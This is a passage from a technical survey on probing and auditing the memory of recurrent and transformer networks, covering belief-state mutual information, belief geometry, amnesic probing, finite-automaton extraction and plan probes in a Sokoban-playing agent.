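Lambrechts and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on a linear readout. They computed the exact belief *b* at each step of the T-maze with Bayes' rule and estimated its mutual information with the hidden state, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other:

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

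The average is over hidden states and beliefs from the same step. If the two are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

Since no one knows these probabilities for a trained network, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network *T* to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. For each estimate they took 10,000 real pairs and shuffled the beliefs to make the mismatched pairs. Training maximises

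$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(h,b)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right]$$

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information. Suppose the hidden state and the belief each contain only the sign. The best *T* gives ln 2 to a pair that agrees and an extremely low score to a pair that disagrees. Real pairs always agree, so the first term is ln 2. Half the shuffled pairs agree, so the average of $e^T$ is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and its logarithm is 0. The difference is ln 2, or one bit.

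They trained agents with five kinds of recurrent cell, including the LSTM and the GRU, and repeated the estimate during training. They also used Mountain Hike, where the agent crosses a mountainous area and receives only noisy measurements of its altitude, and a version in which it doesn't know which way it is facing. They couldn't compute exact beliefs in either environment, so they represented each belief by a set of sampled states.

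| Environment | Linear correlation of information with return | Rank correlation | Least information among the best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 5 bits |
| T-maze, 50 steps, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | not given |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | not given |

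The noise-free 50-step maze has two layouts of 51 squares each. An agent that follows the best route visits all 102 squares equally often, so the belief contains at most $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, which suggests the estimates are close to the true values.

An agent can exceed the 5-bit threshold without remembering the sign. Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern the agent's position and only 1 concerns the layout. An agent that always knew its position but had forgotten the sign would therefore have 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction. At 6.5 bits, however, at least 0.8 must concern the layout. Estimating the two parts separately would show directly whether an agent remembers the sign.

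The correlations between information and return need similar care because both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. It is fairer to compare different cells at the same point in training. In the 50-step maze, the cells with higher returns also had more information about the belief, and the LSTM lagged on both.

In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues gave the agent noisy readings of one or four extra variables that wandered at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, most of the hidden states held more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. In the T-maze, though, one of the less common cells failed to discard even a single irrelevant variable. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU's hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was far more to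 know about them. A large amount of information about a variable therefore doesn't show that the variable matters to the agent.

The GRU's hidden state also kept changing long after the agent had learned the best policy. Two versions of an agent can behave identically and hold different amounts of information, so an auditor should probe the version that will be used.

They also measured how much information the GRU's hidden state carried about the belief when between 0% and 100% of the agent's chosen actions were replaced with random ones. This information rose during training at every level of randomness, including 100%, but was lower when more actions were random. This may be because the hidden state tracks the belief less well on unfamiliar histories. But random actions also change which squares the agent visits, which changes the maximum possible information, so the size of the drop doesn't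 measure how much worse the tracking is.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) also studied recurrent networks that learn to estimate future reward. They used these networks to model how animals might estimate future reward without computing beliefs explicitly.

### Containing a belief and being one

High mutual information shows that the hidden state contains the belief, but the hidden state may also contain much else. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) test for this extra content by mapping in both directions between the hidden state and the belief. One of their tasks is a bandit, a choice between two slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. The correct belief depends only on how many times each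 arm has won and lost, so a win followed by a loss on the same arm warrants the same belief as a loss followed by a win.

If an agent's hidden state records the order of its observations as well as its belief, a map from hidden states to beliefs can be perfect, but the reverse map can't, because the same belief can correspond to different hidden states. Kuo and colleagues train a small network for each direction. They measure how far the mapped states are from the true ones and how much the reward changes when the agent uses the mapped states to choose its actions.

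By this test, agents trained only on reward could act almost perfectly even when their states were not equivalent to the correct belief. Kuo and colleagues compared them with agents whose recurrent part learned only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate network learned to act from its output. The predictive agents' states were closer to the belief across a wide range of tasks. The difference affected behaviour in a bandit with eleven arms, where one arm gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the last gives 1 or less, in an amount that reveals which arm gives 5. Only the predictive agents learned to give up immediate reward for that information.

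Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, conclude from behaviour alone that an ordinary recurrent agent carries a belief about its task from one episode to the next. Their agents play several episodes in a row of the same unknown task, so they can use one episode to learn about the next. Alver and Precup compared this agent with one whose memory was erased between episodes but that was told the task after the first episode. In a bandit where one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, both agents won 9.5 times out of 10 on average, the best possible result when the first pull is a guess.

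Their comparison shows that knowing the task is enough to explain the behaviour, but not that the memory holds nothing else. It also doesn't test for graded beliefs, because a single pull reveals which arm gives the reward.

### The geometry of beliefs

When there are only a few hidden states, the beliefs form a pattern that an experimenter can plot and compare with the network's activity. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with transformers, which look back over the whole sequence at each step and don't have to carry everything in one vector. They trained the transformers to predict the next symbol from small hidden Markov models. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, each typical of one state. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues use, the belief changes as follows:

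| Symbols seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| a, a | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| a, b | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| b, a | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one of the three possibilities. Longer sequences add more points, which form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

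Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the transformer's predictions did.

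A network trained to predict the next symbol might represent only that symbol's probabilities. Results on Mess3 can't rule this out, because in that process the next-symbol probabilities closely follow the beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If an observer knows where the cycle starts and has just seen its first bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the probability that the next two bits are both 0 is 0.5 if the first bit was 0, and zero if it was 1. A good predictor therefore has to remember the first bit, even though it doesn't affect the next symbol.

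The pairwise distances between the transformer's belief representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that affect only the prediction of symbols after the next one.

Shai and colleagues found the full RRXOR pattern only when they combined all the transformer's layers. A transformer can drop information from its last layer because it can look back at earlier symbols. A recurrent network can't look back. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield which implies that a recurrent network must hold everything the past reveals about the whole future if it predicts the next symbol as well as possible. If it discarded a difference that matters later, some later prediction would be worse.

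The theorem is about what information a network contains, not how the network encodes it. For example, Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly, but its beliefs are not linearly readable.

### Beliefs without a finite list of hidden causes

The probabilities in Mess3 refer to three hidden states, which makes it natural to say that the network has beliefs about hidden causes. That description does not fit the Bloch Walk and Moon processes from earlier, which no finite HMM can produce. Riechers and colleagues define them with generalized hidden Markov models, which have a starting row vector *η*, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each symbol *x*, and a fixed column vector *u*. The probability of a sequence is

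$$\Pr(x_1 \cdots x_n) = \eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, u$$

In an ordinary HMM, the vector *η* and the matrices $T^{(x)}$ contain probabilities, and *u* contains only ones. A generalized HMM, like Jaeger's OOMs, may have negative entries. After each symbol *x*, the new state is $\eta T^{(x)}$ divided by $\eta T^{(x)} u$. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) calls this state the predictive vector.

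The Bloch Walk process has four symbols, 0 to 3, and a state of three numbers that starts at (1, 0, 0), where every symbol has probability 0.25. With Riechers and colleagues' settings, a 0 changes the state to (1, 0, 0.27). Another 0 then has probability 0.269, a 1 has 0.231, and the other two symbols still have 0.25 each. If a 2 comes next, the state becomes (1, 0.27, −0.26), and a 1 is now more likely than a 0. The last two numbers indicate which symbols the history favours and by how much, but they are not probabilities of hidden states.

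Riechers and colleagues' networks had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight symbols. For the Bloch Walk, training reduced the error of the linear map from all the layers to the predictive vector by more than 80% in both LSTMs and transformers. Most of the drop came in the first 20 to 40 rounds. The error for the HMM that remembers only the last three symbols stayed high throughout training.

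The $R^2$ values for the angles between states break down by process as follows, for transformers and LSTMs together.

| Process | Smallest exact model | Fit to that model | Fit to the three-symbol HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | HMM with 3 states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 3 numbers, no finite HMM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 3 numbers, no finite HMM or quantum model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

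These results favour describing the hidden state as a set of predictions. Infinitely many HMMs can produce the same sequences, so training data can't determine which set of hidden causes a network should represent. These HMMs all give the same predictions after each history. Riechers and colleagues still call the predictive vector a belief, but note that it is always a belief about the future and only sometimes about hidden variables.

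The comparison with the three-symbol HMM is weaker evidence. For the Bloch Walk, that HMM has 64 states, one for each combination of the last three symbols. After three symbols, its belief always puts all the probability on one state, so a good fit would require the network to represent the 64 combinations as unrelated cases. A vector of 64 numbers is also harder to fit than a vector of three. A smaller HMM with overlapping states might match the network better, although it could never be exact.

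### Larger models and agents that act

Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. With many more states, computing the correct beliefs becomes impractical, so the experimenter has no exact labels for the probe. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language or board games the belief would have more dimensions than the network's internal vector, so a network could hold it only in compressed form.

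*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests whether a model tracks a hidden variable in text that looks natural. A language model writes the text while the experimenters push its internal activity in one of eight directions. A random process determines when the direction switches, moving around the eight as if on a ring. Because the experimenters control this process, the correct belief about the hidden variable is known.

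When text has no planted structure, an experimenter has to search for belief-like shapes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large language model for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such shapes can arise by accident, because several features that each cover part of a region can look like corners even when the best single feature already contains all the predictive information. Only one group passed both a prediction test and a test that intervened on the model.

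The networks in these geometry studies also predicted sequences that they had no influence on. Training penalizes a passive predictor for every symbol it gets wrong, which gives it an incentive to retain everything that helps prediction. An agent trained on reward lacks this incentive, as the agents that discarded irrelevant variables show, and its choices determine which histories it sees. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to transformers trained on interacting agents, in processes where the experimenters can still compute the beliefs exactly.

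### Removing what the probe reads

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their transformers use the beliefs to update anything. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) propose testing whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the network's activity and observing how its behaviour changes. They tried this on the language model BERT and found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how important the property was for predicting words.

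Removing a property is harder than it sounds. A common method deletes the direction *w* that a linear probe uses, where *w* has length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Jiang gives an example of how this fails. Suppose a network stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy just as well. The network's performance collapses if it relies on the first copy and does not change if it relies on the second, even though the information is still present in both cases.

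Jiang tested this on transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, using tasks such as tracking whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. After deleting one direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On a bracket-counting task, one transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though a new probe could still read the count perfectly.

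A more thorough method deletes one direction, fits a new probe, deletes the direction that probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random ones. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when everything the probes could read was removed, but less than 3% when the random directions were deleted. Deleting a single direction had reduced one pretrained Mamba model's accuracy by only 0.02%, which an experimenter could have taken as proof that the model didn't use the information.

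A network may use a variable at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. In every pretrained model Jiang tested, deleting the variable did the most damage several layers before the probe's best layer.

Jiang's method still misses information that no linear probe can read. Suppose an agent stores two numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, which are equal after an "Up" sign and opposite after a "Down" sign. A linear probe for the sign scores at chance even before any deletion, but the agent can tell which sign it saw by multiplying the numbers. In Mamba, Jiang also deleted directions from the values that pass between layers, not from the memory that passes between steps. To test memory, an auditor would have to delete information from everything the network carries from one step to the next. In an LSTM, this includes the memory cells and the output vector, since either could preserve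 a copy.

An agent may not act on its belief, even if it needs the information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures this by combining a probe's estimate of the belief with an estimate, based on the agent's choices, of how much it values each state. Suppose that in the T-maze where one sign in five is wrong, a probe reads a belief of 0.8 that the reward is in the upper arm. Turning up is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.18 on average, and turning down is worth 0.72, so an agent that turns down loses an average of 2.46 by acting against its belief. If the agent knew the layout for certain, it would always earn 4, which is 0.82 more than the average for turning up.

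The calculation separates bad choices from missing information, but it treats the probe's reading as the agent's belief. A large gap could mean that the agent ignores what it believes, or that the probe reads a number the agent doesn't use to make decisions. The paper's agents see the whole grid at every step, so their choices don't test whether an agent acts on a belief it has to remember.

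## Reducing a recurrent network to a finite machine

A probe tests for a quantity the auditor chose in advance. Some researchers instead try to replace the whole network with a finite machine, which has a list of states, a rule that gives the next state for each input, and an output for each state. If the machine behaves exactly as the network does, an auditor can go through its states one by one to see what information the network has to store.

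### When two histories share a state

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must report at each step whether the number of 1s so far is even. The correct answer is "odd" after either "1" or "100", and the answers will still match if the same further input follows both, so the two strings can share a state. In general, two histories should share a state exactly when their correct answers match now and after any further input given to both. This rule sorts all strings into two groups, so two states are enough. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

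The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies to any task of accepting some strings and rejecting others. Two strings belong to the same group if, whatever continuation is added to both, the results are either both accepted or both rejected. A finite machine for the task exists exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per group. Grouping strings this way merges identical rows of the system-dynamics matrix, whereas choosing core tests selects columns.

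van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched such groups form. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten 0s and 1s, and its error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000. To extract a machine, they treated the hidden vector after each string as a state, so strings with the same vector shared one. During training the machine first grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Then states merged until the machine was finite, and the network became correct at every length. No continuation could separate the strings in any of the 103,460 pairs that merged.

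They attribute the merging to gradient descent, which can correct a wrong output by moving a string's vector toward a nearby one whose output is already right. The merging happened only with enough training data and small initial weights. Otherwise the network still fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of length 100.

Many equivalent strings never merged, so the final machine had far more than two states. A standard minimization algorithm then reduced it to two. Two different hidden vectors can therefore be equivalent in behaviour.

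### Learning a machine from queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts a machine with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine matches the network on all strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

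Take a network that accepts a string when its number of 1s is a multiple of three. Membership queries give these answers:

| String | On its own | Followed by another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |

L\* starts with only the first column of answers, in which "1" and "11" have the same answer. It builds a two-state machine that rejects every string containing a 1. The string "111" is a counterexample, since the network accepts it. L\* then adds the second column, which separates "1" from "11", and the resulting three-state machine is correct.

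Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries by building a second, rougher machine from the hidden vectors. They divide the space of vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, and trace both machines in parallel. If one region matches two different L\* states, there is some continuation that L\*'s machine accepts from one state and rejects from the other. They run the network on the histories that led to that region, each followed by that continuation. The result either gives L\* a counterexample or shows that the region is too coarse, in which case they split it.

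The method confirms every counterexample by running the network, so each state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But the two machines can match each other and still both differ from the network.

In one set of experiments, they trained nine GRUs on random machines with ten states and three input symbols. With a 30-second limit, eight extractions gave 10 or 11 states and the ninth gave 155. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks about 99.9% of the time. An older method, which cuts the range of each hidden value in half, often produced more than 60,000 states and didn't finish in 1,000 seconds.

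Extraction can also be useful when it fails to find a compact machine. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The last machine L\* proposed for this network had 134 states and close to random accuracy on the training strings, so it was nearly useless as a description.

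### Quantizing a policy's memory

An agent that plays a video game receives images and chooses among several actions. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such an agent into a Moore machine, a finite machine in which each state determines one action. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its hidden vectors and the features it computes from each image.
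2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. One handles hidden vectors and the other handles image features. Every value in a code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the agent, so that its memory passes through a code at every step. If this changes its behaviour, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
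4. Run the agent again, list the codes that occur, record which memory code follows each combination of memory and observation, and merge equivalent states.

A code with 64 values has about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible settings, but the agent that played Pong used only about 380 of them.

Koul and colleagues first tried three synthetic tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task needs only the current observation, another needs only a count of steps, and the third needs both. The extracted machines had the correct 4, 10 and 10 states in all but one of twelve settings. The exception, with the shortest codes on the third task, had 50 states and 98% accuracy.

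They also tested standard string languages, including one that requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s. With a memory code of 16 values, the machine had the correct four states, but with a code of 8 values it had 115 states and 96% accuracy. A code that is too short can therefore produce a larger machine, probably because the machine also has to reproduce the code's errors.

On Atari games, they tried four combinations of code lengths for each agent:

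| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The best machines kept 55% of the score in Breakout and 79% in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press fire after clearing the first board, but the machine didn't and ran out of time.

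Some of the machines are small because the agents' strategies are simple. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling machine plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the image. In the Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the machine needs no memory.

### Decision points that the score doesn't need

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimized machines hard to interpret because minimization had merged very different game situations into the same state. They instead searched the larger, unminimized machines for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time, leaving each one out if the score stayed within a set tolerance.

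No decision points remained in any of the seven deterministic Atari games studied, and the machines could play fixed sequences of actions without performing worse. One Pong machine had branched on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but using a single branch scored just as well.

A machine that reacts only to the current image can thus play Pong perfectly, and so can one that follows a memorised sequence of actions and ignores the images. Both work because, in a deterministic game, the same actions always produce the same images. Neither machine shows which information the original network uses. Removing a branch tests whether the score depends on it, but the unpruned Pong machine responded to the ball's position even though it didn't need to.

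Observations mattered more in tasks with random variation. The machines for CartPole and for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, each kept two decision points. The machines for Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, kept 184 of 195 with one pair of code lengths and 230 of 249 with another.

### Controllers with a verified value

An experimenter who has an exact model of the environment can calculate a finite machine's expected reward instead of estimating it from simulations. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do this for machines extracted from recurrent agents. They pair each state of the environment with each memory state of the machine and solve the resulting equations.

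They criticise Koul and colleagues' codes because the number of possible memory states grows exponentially with the length of the code. Their own method fixes the number of states in advance and trains a second network to imitate the agent using only those states. With three memory states, the controller for a maze scored 8.54, compared with about 8.86 for the recurrent agent. In a drone task with 520,000 environment states, the controller scored 0.58 and the recurrent agent 0.61. Such a small number of memory states is enough partly because these controllers also use the current observation to choose actions.

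The gap was larger in some tasks where one controller had to work in thousands of variants of an environment. In one of these tasks, Hudák and colleagues let the memory of the same imitation network take continuous values, and the network then matched the agent, so the limit on memory had caused the gap.

The calculated value applies to the controller, not to the network it imitates. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) likewise notes that proofs about its extracted machines carry over to the original networks only under extra conditions.

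### Comparing continuations from the outside

The Myhill-Nerode rule can also test a model without access to its hidden state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two such tests on models that predict sequences. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them (the true set) with the shortest that the model allows after only one (the model's set). Recall is the share of the true set that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's set that is correct.

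Checking one step at a time can miss serious failures. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A model that picks a column at random stores nothing about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

In their main experiment, they trained transformers, not recurrent networks, on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections, based on records of taxi rides. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

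| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict because it samples 30 continuations and fails a pair of histories if any turn has a probability above 0.01 after one history but not after the other. If such a mismatch occurred at random on just 1% of turns, a continuation of 50 turns would contain at least one 39% of the time, and 30 continuations would almost always contain one. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model treats the two histories as unrelated.

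Two further results are harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and the map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half its turns were detours.

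Transformers trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

### Tests on recurrent models

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply a related test to recurrent models. They give each true state a random label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled histories, and look at its predictions for other histories. Across many labellings, histories in the same state should get the same prediction, and histories in different states should often get different ones. Both measures have a perfect score of 1.

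The two tasks were a walk along a line of five positions and the game Othello. After ordinary training, the models' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal about 90% of the time in Othello.

| Model | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
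| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Both measures are necessary. A basic recurrent network with no previous training on Othello scored 0.99 for telling different boards apart but only 0.23 for treating identical boards alike.

The recurrent models did better than the transformer on the line, but this advantage mostly disappeared in Othello. All the models tended to give similar predictions for different boards with the same legal next moves, which suggests that they grouped boards by those moves. The test trains the model further, so its scores measure what the model readily learns about states, and an auditor can't treat them as measurements of the original hidden state.

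### Where finite machines break down

Some environments, such as float/reset, have no exact finite machine. Float/reset's predictions differ for every number of floats since the last reset, but an approximation may be good enough. A machine with 21 states could count up to 19 floats and treat all higher counts as one state that gives r1 a probability of 0.2, with an error below 0.006.

If a modeller merges predictions that are only approximately equal, the resulting machine may depend on which pair they merge first. For example, if predictions can merge when they differ by at most 0.05, then 0.50 can merge with 0.46, and 0.46 with 0.42, but 0.50 can't merge with 0.42.

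A recurrent network on a computer is technically already a finite machine because it stores numbers with limited precision, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* notes. But 64 hidden values of 32 bits each allow $2^{2048}$ combinations, too many to list. Continuous observations can also make the set of possible inputs too large to list. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend extraction to very large or infinite sets of input symbols, but they tested it on formal languages, not on agents.

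Another weakness is that recordings contain only the transitions that occurred. Before merging, one of Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had 380 states and 374 observations, or 142,120 possible combinations, and they could fill in transitions only for the combinations the agent encountered. Filling in the rest would require many more experiments, with the drawbacks described earlier. The minimization algorithm they used can merge states that differ only in transitions no one has observed. This may explain why Danesh and colleagues' Lunar Lander machine dropped from a score of 205 to 147 when they minimized it from 1,389 states to 19. A fully equivalent machine would have scored the same, apart from chance.

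Machines can also be too large to read. For some networks, Weiss and colleagues' method produced machines with more than 30,000 states. Even smaller machines can be laborious to check. One minimized Boxing machine had 14 states and 88 observations, or up to 1,232 transitions. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, different episodes mostly visited different states, and the machines became too large to analyse. They suggest that the quantization may have been inadequate, or that the agents may really have stored many separate action patterns and followed whichever best matched the current observations.

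## Plans in the hidden state of a Sokoban-playing agent

For some agents, listing every state is impractical. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player and four boxes can stand on an empty 8-by-8 board in about 38 million ways, and each level adds its own walls and targets. Researchers have nevertheless examined one type of Sokoban agent in unusual detail. They read the agent's later moves from its hidden state, changed those moves by editing the hidden state, and traced how the network's weights produce them.

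### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

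The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board. Each square has its own 32 numbers, and each update computes them mainly from the previous numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. A channel is one of the 32 numbers taken across all squares, so it forms a map of the board. DRC(3,3) stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times before each move, giving nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick.

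The agent learns from reward alone and has no separate world model, yet it behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) network that solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. Holding it still for the first six steps of each level gave it more time to compute and raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points.

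In Sokoban, unlike in the T-maze, the agent sees the whole board, so it needs no belief about unseen facts. An auditor can instead look for a plan, meaning a prediction of the agent's own later moves. The game has no randomness, so if the agent always takes its top-rated action, the board and the hidden state together determine every later move and must contain information about those moves. The open questions are whether a simple probe can read this information and whether the agent uses it.

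### Reading a plan square by square

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats the plan as a map. For each square, one probe predicts the direction of the agent's next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe predicts up, down, left, right or never.

The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the run, so no one has to judge what a good plan would have been. If a probe outputs "right" for a box's square and the agent later pushes the box down, the output was wrong.

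The smaller probes are linear and use only the 32 memory-cell values at the square in question, so they have 160 weights for the five answers. The larger probes use the 3-by-3 patch around the square and have 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted both kinds to 3,000 runs and scored them on 1,000 runs in other levels. As a baseline, they fitted the same kinds of probe to the raw observation, which records what stands on each square.

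The correct answer for most squares is "never", so they scored the probes with macro F1, which, like balanced accuracy, gives each answer equal weight. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaging their results for each answer gives these scores:

| Prediction | Probe's input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
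|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because it is hard to predict the routes that will cross a square from what stands on it. A wider patch improves the baseline much more than it improves the probes of the hidden state. The network therefore seems to store most of the plan for a square at that square, after gathering information from the rest of the board.

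Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list, with one entry for the next move, one for the move after that, and so on. They trained linear probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a whole layer of the network. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only slightly better than probes of the raw observation. The plan is thus much easier to decode by location on the board than by time step.

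In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted similar probes to their own agent, using the hardest standard levels. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

### Time to think

If the agent builds its plan gradually, the plan should improve while the agent stands still. In each of 1,000 runs, Bush and colleagues held their agent in place for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The plans decoded at later ticks matched the agent's eventual moves better.

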